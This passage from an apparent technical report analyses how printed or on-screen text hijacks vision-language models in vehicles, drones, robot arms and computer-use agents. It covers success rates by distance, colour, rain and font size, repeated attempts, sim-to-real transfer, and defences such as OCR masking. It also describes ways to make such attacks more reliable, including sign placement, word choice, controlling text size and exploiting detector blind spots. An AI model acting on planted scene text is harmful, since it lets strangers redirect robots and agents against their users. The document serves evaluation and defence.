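| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Tracking | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The columns without a sign are useful because InternVL often makes the unsafe choice even when no sign is present. In the driving test, the sign raised its rate of unsafe choices by only 18 points, much less than the 51.3% figure suggests.

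GPT-4o was at least as vulnerable to the printed signs as to most of the digital ones. The researchers changed the lighting, the position of the obstacle and the placement of the sign, but report only one rate for each placement. The results therefore show that the attack works under ordinary variation in a hallway, but not which conditions weaken it.

GPT-4o's explanations strongly suggest that it could read the signs. In one example, it noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended doing so because the sign suggested it was safe.

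Variation in viewpoint also limits how far an attacker can tailor a sign. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate landing sign for each image, the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4o was 84.4% on those images but 48.4% on new ones. A sign designed to work across several images did almost as well on new images (71.4%) as on the original ones (72.8%). In simulated flights, with the drone's height, angle and lighting changing throughout, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safer roof.

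The comparison runs on the vehicle had no signs, so they don't show what effect a sign with harmless text would have. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral note as a control. Its VLMs planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, based on photographs from a fixed overhead camera.

Across 20 attack notes, the attack success rate was 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. An attack succeeded only if the model chose both the item and the basket specified in the note. Each model's 1,800 attack trials were ten repeats of 180 distinct situations, so they provide less evidence than 1,800 independent trials would. The camera and the note stayed in fixed positions, which makes this close to a controlled test with real paper.

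The models' explanations suggest different reasons for failure. Gemini's tended to mention the note and reject it, while GPT-4o's tended not to mention it, which Samarakoon and colleagues call perceptual inattention. But a model can read a note and leave it out of a brief explanation, so the omission doesn't prove that GPT-4o failed to read it.

### Colour and rain

Burbano and colleagues used a search program to choose both the wording and the colours of their signs. Using the chosen colours instead of plain ones such as black and white raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 25.5% to 72.8% for drone landing and from 86.5% to 92.0% for tracking. The rate against InternVL rose by about eight percentage points in each test.

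Colour probably accounts for less than the 47-point jump suggests. The plain-colour tests used every phrase on the researchers' shortlist, while the full method used the best combination of phrase and colours, so some of the gain comes from a better phrase. Higher contrast is unlikely to explain any effect of colour, because black on white already has the maximum. Some colours may make the text look like an official sign to the models, but the study doesn't test this. UC Santa Cruz says in *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that it isn't yet clear why appearance matters.

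Weather is the least tested condition. In one test in the CHAI paper, software drew rain over images that already contained the signs. The table shows the ASR in percent.

| Test | GPT-4o, dry | GPT-4o, rain | InternVL, dry | InternVL, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 71.4 | 72.0 | 52.2 | 62.5 |
| Tracking | 91.0 | 80.1 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

InternVL's ASR rose by ten points in rain in both tests, which would not be expected if rain makes text harder to read. Its dry results have error margins of about ten points, so the increase may be due to chance. Rain might also cause the model to make more mistakes unrelated to the sign, but the paper doesn't report how often it makes mistakes on rainy images without a sign.

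A filter can add rain streaks to a finished picture, but it doesn't put drops on the lens or soak the paper. UC Santa Cruz said in early 2026 that its research group planned tests in conditions such as heavy rain.

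## What makes an attack reliable

In the vehicle tests by Ling and colleagues, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 93% of the time with the sign 1 m away and 36% of the time at 5 m. Calling that sign reliable could mean that it works under one stated condition, on average over the conditions a system meets, at least once if the system sees it several times, or under conditions the attacker picks. The five measurements from 1 m to 5 m give a different figure for each meaning.

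| Meaning of "reliable" | GPT-4o and the printed sign |
|---|---|
| Success under one condition | 36% at 5 m, 93% at 1 m |
| Average success over the conditions met | 74%, if all five distances are equally common |
| At least one success in five exposures | 93% to 99.98%, depending on how closely the outcomes are linked |
| Success under conditions the attacker chooses | 93%, if the attacker can get the camera within 1 m |

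Only the first row is measured directly. The others depend on an assumption about how often each distance occurs, how the exposures relate to one another, or what the attacker controls.

### Average success over the conditions a system meets

An exposure is one occasion on which the model receives the attacker's text. If w(c) is the share of exposures that happen under visual condition c, the average success is

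Σ w(c) × ASR(c),

where the shares add up to 1. A controlled test can measure ASR(c). The shares depend on the deployment, so two operators with the same model can have quite different averages.

The shares can even change which of two models is more vulnerable. In the font-size tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, Mistral had a higher ASR than Qwen at 20 pixels but a lower one at 6 pixels. The next table shows the averages for a system that receives text only at those two sizes. The first and last rows are the measured rates.

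| Share of exposures at 6 pixels | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| 80% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| 90% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| 100% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

When half the text is small, Mistral is more vulnerable by eight points. Once more than about 74% of the text is small, the other model is more vulnerable. The gap is only two points at 80%, which could be chance with 1,000 prompts per size, but it is over five points at 90% and probably real. If the 20-pixel figures come from the study's other run, the switch happens at 78% instead.

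As with heavy blur, some of the successes in Qwen's 23.9% may be misreadings that the judge accepted. If misreadings add nine points more to Qwen's figure than to Mistral's, there is no reversal, and Mistral is at least as vulnerable at every mix of sizes.

An average can also hide where the risk is. Mistral's 44% is the average of a 15% ASR on half of the exposures and a 74% ASR on the other half. An operator who knows which screens show the larger text would do better to look at the two rates separately.

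### Five frames on the way to a sign

A vehicle driving towards a sign photographs it more than once. Suppose it takes one frame at each of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, where GPT-4o's ASRs were 36%, 70%, 82%, 91% and 93%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.64 × 0.30 × 0.18 × 0.09 × 0.07 = 99.98%,

and the chance that all five succeed is

0.36 × 0.70 × 0.82 × 0.91 × 0.93 = 17%.

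The chance that at least three of the five succeed is about 92%, the sum of the probabilities of the 16 combinations with three or more successes.

But the frames aren't independent, because they show the same sign to the same model, usually with the same user request and a similar background. If GPT-4o ignores the sign at 3 m because it conflicts with the request, it will probably ignore it at 2 m too. An agent that keeps its earlier outputs in memory may also stick to its first decision.

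The measured rates can't show how strong this link is. An ASR of 82% at 3 m could mean that every approach has an 82% chance of success, or that the sign always works for 82% of the requests and never for the rest.

In the extreme case, a sign that works at one distance on a given approach also works at every closer distance. At least one frame then succeeds in 93% of approaches, the success rate at 1 m. Most frames succeed in 82%, the rate at 3 m, and all of them succeed in 36%, the rate at 5 m.

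| When the system acts on the sign | Independent frames | Fully linked frames |
|---|---|---|
| Any one frame succeeds | 99.98% | 93% |
| At least three of five succeed | 92% | 82% |
| All five succeed | 17% | 36% |

The real figures probably lie between the two columns. Correlation between frames makes at least one success less likely and success on every frame more likely. If an engineer requires five frames to agree and multiplies the single-frame rates, they would expect the attack to succeed 17% of the time, but the true rate could be twice that.

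The link can raise or lower the figure for a majority vote. It lowers the figure here, but would raise it from 25% to 36% if all five frames were taken at 5 m.

Which row applies depends on how the vehicle uses its frames. If it acts on each output immediately, one success at 4 m may be enough to stop it, in which case it never captures the closer frames. An attacker who wants the vehicle to follow a wrong route for several seconds may need success on many frames in a row.

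None of the three rules covers a model that takes several video frames together and gives one answer. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the time dimension of video input as unexplored in current VLM designs, though its attack alters pixels in driving footage rather than adding text.

### Repeated attempts against agents

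The evidence on repeated attempts is better for software agents than for cameras. It covers any instructions planted in an agent's input, not only text in images, but the arithmetic is the same.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five malicious tasks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, fewer than one attack in a billion would fail all 25 times. The rate reached only 80% because the tasks differed so much in difficulty. Repeating an attack helps only on tasks where it has some chance of working, and averaging a few easy tasks with a few nearly impossible ones makes them all look moderately easy.

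Results for later Claude models are also lower than the independent prediction. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for an Opus 4.6 agent using a graphical interface come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

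| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

An attack that gets through Opus 4.5 less than once in twenty attempts still succeeds more than half the time for someone who can try 100 times. Safeguards helped the Opus 4.6 agent but didn't stop a persistent attacker, whose success rate with safeguards on was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

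Opus 5 does far better. Attacks succeed against it within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but if about 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still show no successes one time in twenty.

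The denominator of a success rate matters as much as the number of attempts. In a browser test of Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported successes as a share of all attacks, which was 1.4%. This figure doesn't show in how many environments the attacker succeeded at least once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed in 76% of environments, but that percentage would be much smaller if the successes came from a few weak environments.

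When VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts.

### When the attacker chooses the conditions

The weighted average does not account for an attacker's influence over the visual conditions. An attacker who can influence the text's size, placement or timing can increase the share of conditions in which the attack works.

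If half the text shown to Mistral is 6 pixels and half is 20, the average ASR is 44%. An attacker who controls the page can make all the text 20 pixels, which raises the ASR to 74%. Choosing the size helps an attacker most when the text would otherwise fall below the model's threshold.

Where a sign is placed affects how often the attack succeeds. Ling and colleagues put the same printed text at three spots in one scene, and the attack success rates were 70%, 82% and 87%. They recommend placing the sign along the vehicle's planned route.

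Timing matters because some user requests suit an attack better than others, as with the emails in VPI-Bench. The attacker can't choose the request, but a planted email can stay in the inbox until the user makes a suitable request.

An attacker can design for a whole range of conditions instead of picking a single good one. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues first stated this idea in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), for image classifiers and surface patterns rather than VLMs and text. Earlier altered images could fool a classifier but often stopped working after a small change of viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues optimised each pattern for its average effect over a chosen distribution of transformations, such as changes in distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. They define success as that average, Σ w(c) × ASR(c), where the attacker picks the shares w(c) in advance.

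One attack used a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. It worked in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints. A printed baseball designed to be labeled an espresso worked in 59 of 100. Across 200 simulated objects, the average success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so some designs worked much less well than others.

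Athalye and colleagues also found that an attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object. Text attacks probably involve a similar trade-off, because large plain letters stay legible through more blur and at greater distances but are also easier for people to notice. The CHAI landing signs designed across several images apply the same principle to text.

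### From one output to a completed action

The vehicle's success rates measure whether a word appeared in the model's output, not whether an action followed. *AgentHijack* (2026) measured both for agents that operate a computer. Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's target text in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted the output as an action in 47.0%, and the computer's state changed as intended in 20.3%. The attack used an optimised image patch instead of readable text, so only the drops after the first figure carry over to typographic attacks. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, produced the target text every time, yet none of the attacks on it changed anything on the computer. Commands can fail because the wrong window is active, the steps are in the wrong order or the agent lacks permission.

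The drop from attempted to completed tasks was smaller for readable text in VPI-Bench. Cao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, controlling a whole computer, attempted the attacker's task in 47.8% of runs on Amazon pages and completed it in 31.7%. On the BBC site, it attempted the task in 19.4% of runs and completed it in 16.7%.

How much is lost depends partly on how many steps the attacker's goal needs. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) planted instructions in the observations of a simulated kitchen robot run by GPT-4o-mini. The robot carried out 63% of the requested actions on average when the goal was to break two objects, but only 15% when it was to put a knife in the microwave, which takes four dependent steps. The researchers fed the text directly into the model's input rather than through a camera, so they treat their rates as an upper bound.

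In that simulator, almost every harmful action the model attempted was executed. Long attacks there therefore failed mostly because the model stopped following them, whereas many of *AgentHijack*'s attacks failed after the model had produced the right words. Real robots may block more harmful actions. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) notes that a planted instruction can change a robot's plan, but the constraints on execution can still block the change.

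A test of a single output can also underestimate an attack. With four of the five kinds of wording that Nagaraja and colleagues tried, the robot typically first referred to the attacker's target between steps 5 and 19 of a possible 30. A test that stopped after one step would have recorded many of those runs as failures.

Attacks with short goals have few points at which they can fail. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups designed to make agents download a file, log in or grant a permission. Undefended agents running Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 89.3% of runs when they had both screenshots and the page's code, and in 92.0% when they had only screenshots. The login criterion was generous, since typing any text on the attacker's sign-in page counted.

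If the attacker only wants to stop the system, a single output can be enough. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates this with a robot arm running GPT-4o. The arm was given a legitimate request, but a nearby artwork contained a few words telling the viewer to stop, and the model raised a false safety alert and refused the request. The vehicle's "stop" command is similar, so the single-frame rates in the distance tests may be close to the rate of completed actions for that goal. For a goal that takes several steps, they may be far too high.

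## When a controlled test predicts a deployed system

An operator who wants to know whether a sign could misdirect a delivery robot will rarely find tests of that robot. Usually, the only tests available are published ones in which software drew words onto images. Transfer is the degree to which a test result holds in deployment. For text attacks, it depends largely on whether models respond to drawn words as they do to words physically present in a scene.

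### The case for drawn text

The argument that they can goes like this:

1. A VLM receives only pixels, so if drawn letters and ink on paper produce similar pixels, they have similar effects.
2. When software redraws the words of a real note in the same photograph, the attack succeeds about as often.
3. Models that resist drawn words also resist real ones, so a ranking based on drawn text holds for real text.
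4. The test shows text at the sizes, angles and levels of blur and contrast that the deployed system meets.
5. So the test's results hold for the deployed system.

The claim about pixels is safe because it is conditional. The claims about success rates and rankings need experiments, and *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for both. Nine people wrote words on sticky notes, put each note beside an unrelated object, such as "taxi" beside a clock, and photographed the scene with their phones. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases.

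The researchers then made two more versions of every photograph. For the clean version, they painted over the writing with the note's colour. For the synthetic version, they drew the same word on the note in a standard font, in the original ink colour. Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word.

Across 99 CLIP-type models, which score how well a label matches an image, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with words drawn in a neat font, which may be easier to read. The difference was smaller for twelve VLMs that generate answers. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for seven of them and the average for all twelve, calculated from the published figures.

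| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Drawn word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 98.6 | 72.0 | 74.4 |

The twelve models rank in almost the same order with handwritten text as with drawn text. The rank correlation is about 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the three most resistant models are the same in both tests.

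This is strong evidence because the photographs come in matched sets. Every version in a set has the same object, background and note, so a difference in accuracy between versions can't come from one having harder pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a reliable proxy for real ones, which is mostly right for average rates and rankings on photographs like these.

Individual models can still depart from the pattern. Gemma 3 12B was almost 13 points less accurate with handwriting (52.0%) than with drawn words. Its accuracy on two older collections of real photographs was 44.6% and 50.5%, closer to its handwriting result, so an operator who relied on the drawn-word result would have underestimated this model's vulnerability.

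A weak model can also look safe. Among the CLIP-type models, the 13 with the lowest accuracy on clean photographs (73% to 91%) had their accuracy change by less than two points when the handwriting was present. They probably can't read well enough for the word to mislead them. The 26-point average includes these models, so it understates the loss for the more accurate models that people would want to use.

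### Similar averages from different photographs

Averages can match even when different attacks succeed. The next table sorts the 1,162 photographs by outcome, averaged over the twelve generative models. An attack succeeds if the model chooses the written word.

| | Drawn word fails | Drawn word succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten word fails | 741 | 96 |
| Handwritten word succeeds | 124 | 201 |

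Handwriting succeeded on 325 photographs (28%) and drawn text on 297 (26%). But drawn text succeeded on only 201 (62%) of the photographs where handwriting did, which is still more than the 26% expected if the outcomes were unrelated.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of outcomes agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Here the outcomes match on 81% of the photographs and would match on 61% by chance, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.5, which is moderate agreement. The averages match more closely mainly because 124 errors in one direction nearly cancel 96 in the other.

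For CLIP-type models with more than 90% accuracy on clean photographs, drawn text succeeded on 341 of the 359 photographs where handwriting succeeded (95%). It also succeeded on 154 photographs where handwriting failed. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.7. For these models, a test with drawn text therefore predicts nearly all the successful handwriting attacks, but it also predicts success for many that fail.

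Both kappas come from averaged tables, and the models behind them differ greatly in vulnerability. Some of the agreement arises because GPT-4o resists nearly every attack and LLaVA-Llama3 resists few, so agreement within a single model is probably weaker. However, a model may answer differently when it receives the same photograph twice, which would lower kappa even if handwriting and fonts were equivalent. Repeat runs on the handwritten photographs would show how much agreement is possible.

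The distinction matters when an operator needs a prediction for a particular scene. Suppose a warehouse manager draws words onto pictures of 50 locations to find out where a handwritten note would confuse a robot. The overall attack success rate might be about right, but at these levels of agreement the test would miss more than a third of the locations where a handwritten note works.

Attack success also varies with the word used. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, printed each of 579 single words on 30,940 photographs and tested a CLIP model. The model chose the printed word as its label less than 5% of the time for some words and more than 20% for others. Words that the model placed closer to the picture's content worked better, and choosing words this way raised success by 21% over a random choice. The notes in SCAM carry unrelated words,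 so an attacker who picks a word to suit the object may do better than SCAM's averages suggest.

### What the comparison holds fixed

The synthetic version in SCAM keeps the photograph, the note and the note's position, so the study compares handwriting with a font. The claim about matching conditions needs a comparison between clean and degraded viewing, which SCAM does not make.

The photographs vary in lighting, angle and camera, but both versions of a scene share that variation. The drawn letters never passed through the lens. Westerhoff and colleagues also shrank every image to 512×512 pixels, which removes much of the damage that a camera does. Shrinking a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide about eightfold reduces a blur of σ = 5 pixels to about 0.6 pixels. At that blur, by the earlier formula, letters 10 pixels wide would keep about 93% of their contrast.

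Most of the notes were probably well above the models' reading thresholds. SigLIP, a family of CLIP-type models, comes in versions that take images 256 and 512 pixels wide. Accuracy was higher at 512 pixels than at 256, rising from 81.0% to 85.7% with handwriting and from 76.0% to 81.1% with drawn words. If many notes had been hard to read at 256 pixels, doubling the width should have strengthened the attack and lowered accuracy, though the versions may differ in more than input size. Larger notes did lower accuracy across the 99 models, but this may be because they are more prominent in the picture rather than easier to read.

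Simulated and real results can stop agreeing when viewing conditions are difficult. In the vehicle tests at 60°, the simulators greatly overestimated the average success rate. SCAM is good evidence about attacks that use a note the camera sees clearly from nearby, but very weak evidence about attacks that use a distant or slanted sign.

Results for one part of a system don't always hold for the whole either. Tested alone, the encoder that LLaVA uses loses 65 points to handwritten attack text, while a similar encoder trained on different data loses 25. But when Westerhoff and colleagues built a version of LLaVA with the second encoder, it did no better on SCAM than the original.

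### Stop signs since 2017

Researchers who study object and traffic-sign recognition have argued for almost a decade about whether attack results transfer from controlled tests to deployed systems. Their attacks mostly use adversarial patterns, which are meaningless to people but push a model towards a wrong answer. Early tests showed that these patterns could still work after being printed and photographed with a phone at close range.

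In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that adversarial examples would still work when seen from a moving car. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs by each of three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. They then ran a detector, which has to locate objects in a scene as well as name them, on the photographs. The table shows how often it found the signs.

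| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a slower search (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 m, two of the methods roughly halved detection, but at 1.5 m none had a visible effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the pattern. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one drive, the detector classified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over its frames.

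The conclusion about distance is less secure than it looks, because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. With 100 prints, the test could easily have failed to reveal a real loss of nine or ten detections at that distance. The detector even found more of the signs altered by L-BFGS than of the unaltered ones, which indicates how noisy the figures are.

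In another part of the same study, the attack worked better at the greater distance. When the researchers designed the one-step patterns against a classifier instead, the detector found 70% as many altered signs as unaltered ones at 0.5 m, but only 23% as many at 1.5 m. They suggest that these coarser patterns show up better from further away. The comparison used only 30 signs, so the 23% reflects about two altered signs detected against nine unaltered ones.

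Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. Athalye and colleagues soon did so by optimising over a range of conditions in advance. Their flat images kept the attacker's label in an average of 96.4% of randomly transformed views.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the method to a real stop sign. They photographed signs at various distances, angles and light levels and designed black and white stickers to work across those photographs. They used photographs as well as simulated changes because they expected simulation to miss some physical effects. The stickers made a classifier misclassify the stop sign as the attacker's chosen sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

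These results don't flatly contradict those of Lu and colleagues, because a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a detector has to find the sign first. According to a summary in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues then tested the new stickers on leading detectors, which were not fooled. They published the result in October as *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that the stickers' designers had shared.

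The qualifier "currently" was justified, because about five months after doubting that physical attacks mattered, the same group built them. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* patterns that fooled two standard detectors, including as physical objects, though the changes to the image had to be large.

### Tests on commercial cars

The results above all come from research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The broadest check is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years.

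The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They designed each attack on two public models because they had no access to the cars' software. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The researchers tested each combination three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

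The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average was 51.6% when attacks were transferred between research models. Both successes involved stop signs and were on the same car. One used the method from 2017, which had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

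Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas an attack that plants a false sign has to work only once.

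Suppose an approach has five separate stretches and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each. Hiding a sign for the whole approach requires the attack to work in all five stretches, which happens 3% of the time. Getting a false sign into memory requires it to work in only one, which happens 97% of the time. A test that averages over the stretches would give 50% in both cases.

Memory can't explain all of the results. All six attacks failed on the only car without such memory, and two of them succeeded on a car that had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

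The tests also covered only sunny afternoons on a rooftop car park at 5 mph. A slow approach gives the camera more chances to detect the sign, which makes hiding it harder. At normal speeds, hiding attacks might do better.

### What carries over to text

The 6.67% figure is not a good estimate for printed instructions. An adversarial pattern exploits peculiarities of the model it was designed on, which another model may not share. Printed words don't depend on such peculiarities, and the sign in the vehicle tests by Ling and colleagues worked against models from four companies because all of them can read English.

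Distance also affects pattern attacks and text attacks differently. A pattern may work best at one particular distance and fail closer up, whereas text on a sign generally becomes easier to read as a car approaches. The majority vote proposed by Lu and colleagues relied on the expectation that attacks would fail as the car got nearer, which does not extend to text.

Text attacks are harder to predict because a VLM can read an instruction without following it, whereas a traffic-sign recogniser has no separate step at which it could disregard a sign it has identified. Training can change how often a VLM follows the instructions it reads without changing how well it reads them, and research on traffic signs doesn't help predict how often it will follow them.

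The effect of memory also applies to text attacks, where it probably favours the attacker. A printed instruction adds something to the scene, so it is more like a false sign than a hidden one. If a robot or agent stores what it has read and acts on it later, the attack may need only one legible frame. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their low success rate is for the kind of attack that memory makes hardest.

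The 2017 dispute also shows that a negative result can quickly become outdated. Lu and colleagues correctly reported that certain attacks failed on certain detectors, but researchers then developed better attacks. A finding that a text attack fails at some size or angle also depends on the wording, the model and the effort put into the attack.

### What a test has to report

To apply a test result, an operator has to be able to match their own system to the tested conditions, starting with effective text size. To calculate it from a font size or a distance in metres, they also need the camera's details and every resizing step, including any that the provider applies. SCAM gives the final image size and the area of each note, but a note's area doesn't determine the height of its letters.

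The test should also give the range of every other condition and a separate success rate for each condition, so that operators can weight the rates by their own mix of conditions. Important combinations, such as small text with blur, need their own measurements. Wang and colleagues set a good example by measuring the light (25,000 to 30,000 lux) and stating the speed and starting distance, so readers can see that the results don't cover a wet night on a main road.

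The attack's language also matters, more for some models than for others. When Ling and colleagues translated their attack, its success rate against GPT-4-turbo fell from 98% in English to 19% in Chinese and 23% in Spanish. Against GPT-4o, it fell only from 95% to 88% in both languages.

A model's name alone doesn't identify exactly what someone tested. SCAM lists dated versions, such as the GPT-4o release of 6 August 2024. Ling and colleagues list some versions with names ending in "latest", a label that providers can point to a newer model at any time, so someone who repeats the test under the same name may get a different model. Model size also matters. In SCAM, GPT-4o mini lost about 15 points to handwriting, while the full GPT-4o lost about 3.

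Benign performance is how well the system does without the attack. One way to control for it is to discard the images that the model already gets wrong. In the test of 579 words, this left 30,940 of 50,000 photographs. If the researchers had kept them all, 38% would have counted as wrong answers before anyone added a word. Another way is to run the same scene with and without the text, as SCAM does. Its clean photographs keep the blank note, so the note itself can't explain the loss of accuracy, although a harmless word on the note would have been a stricter control.

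Finally, researchers have to report how many times they ran each condition. When an attack never succeeds, the number of runs limits what anyone can conclude about its true success rate. The table shows the highest rate that is still plausible, meaning that any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no successes.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
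| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Three failures on one car are compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. Together, the commercial tests are convincing because they contain 84 failed runs across 28 combinations, but they can't show that any single combination is safe. Sending one photograph 300 times measures how consistently the model responds to that photograph, so an operator who wants the attack's success rate for a whole site needs to test different signs in different places.

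## Defences under the same variation

Defences need testing under varied visual conditions as much as attacks do, because a filter that catches large, clean letters may miss small or faint ones. The table lists the main kinds of defence and what each depends on.

| Defence | How it works | Visual conditions it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | The operator tells the model to ignore text in images | None directly, but the model has to separate the scene's words from the user's |
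| Masking | An OCR program finds text and software covers it | Text has to be large, sharp and upright enough for the OCR program |
| Screenshot classifier | A separate program labels each screenshot as safe or malicious | Screenshots have to resemble the ones its developers used to set it up |
| Embedding distance | Software flags images that an embedding model places close to known attack text | Text has to be clear enough for the embedding model |
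| Changed encoder | Developers weaken the parts of the vision encoder that carry written words | The same parts have to carry small, tilted and blurred words |
| Limits on actions | Software blocks certain actions or asks the user first | None, if the rule doesn't use the image |

### Text that the model reads and the detector misses

Masking and most filters rely on a separate program to find the text. That program has its own legibility limit, which rarely matches the model's. If the model can read smaller or fainter text than the detector can, an attack in the gap gets through. The detector's miss rate alone doesn't measure this risk, because some of the text it misses is illegible to the model too. If compliance is the same for missed text as for other text,

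ASR with the detector = P(missed and read) × P(comply | read).

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the model follows half of the instructions it reads. It also assumes that, at each font size, the detector is equally likely to miss text whether or not the model can read it.

| Text | Detector misses | Model reads | ASR without detector | ASR with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
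| Small | 60% | 90% | 45% | 27% |
| Tiny | 95% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Without the detector, small text works slightly less well than large text. With it, small text works about eleven times as often. A test that used only large text would suggest that the detector stops 95% of successful attacks, but it stops only 40% of those in small text. (Independence probably makes the gap look too wide, since a smudged word is hard for both programs.)

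The operator could make the detector more sensitive. Suppose this cuts the miss rate for small text from 60% to 10% but increases the false-alarm rate from 2% to 30%. If ten of 10,000 screenshots contain a small-text attack, the original setting catches four attacks and produces about 200 false alarms. The more sensitive setting catches nine and produces about 3,000. Ordinary signs, labels and dialog boxes, which the system has to read to do its job, would trigger many of those false alarms.

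Real detectors show both problems. In tests by Song and colleagues, the OCR program recovered fewer characters than any of the ten VLMs. To narrow this gap, the screenshot detector in *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs OCR twice, the second time on a copy with its near-white areas inverted to bring out faint text. Without the inverted copy, it catches 57% of attacks instead of 66%. The inversion acts only on near-white areas, so it wouldn't help with faint text on a dark page.

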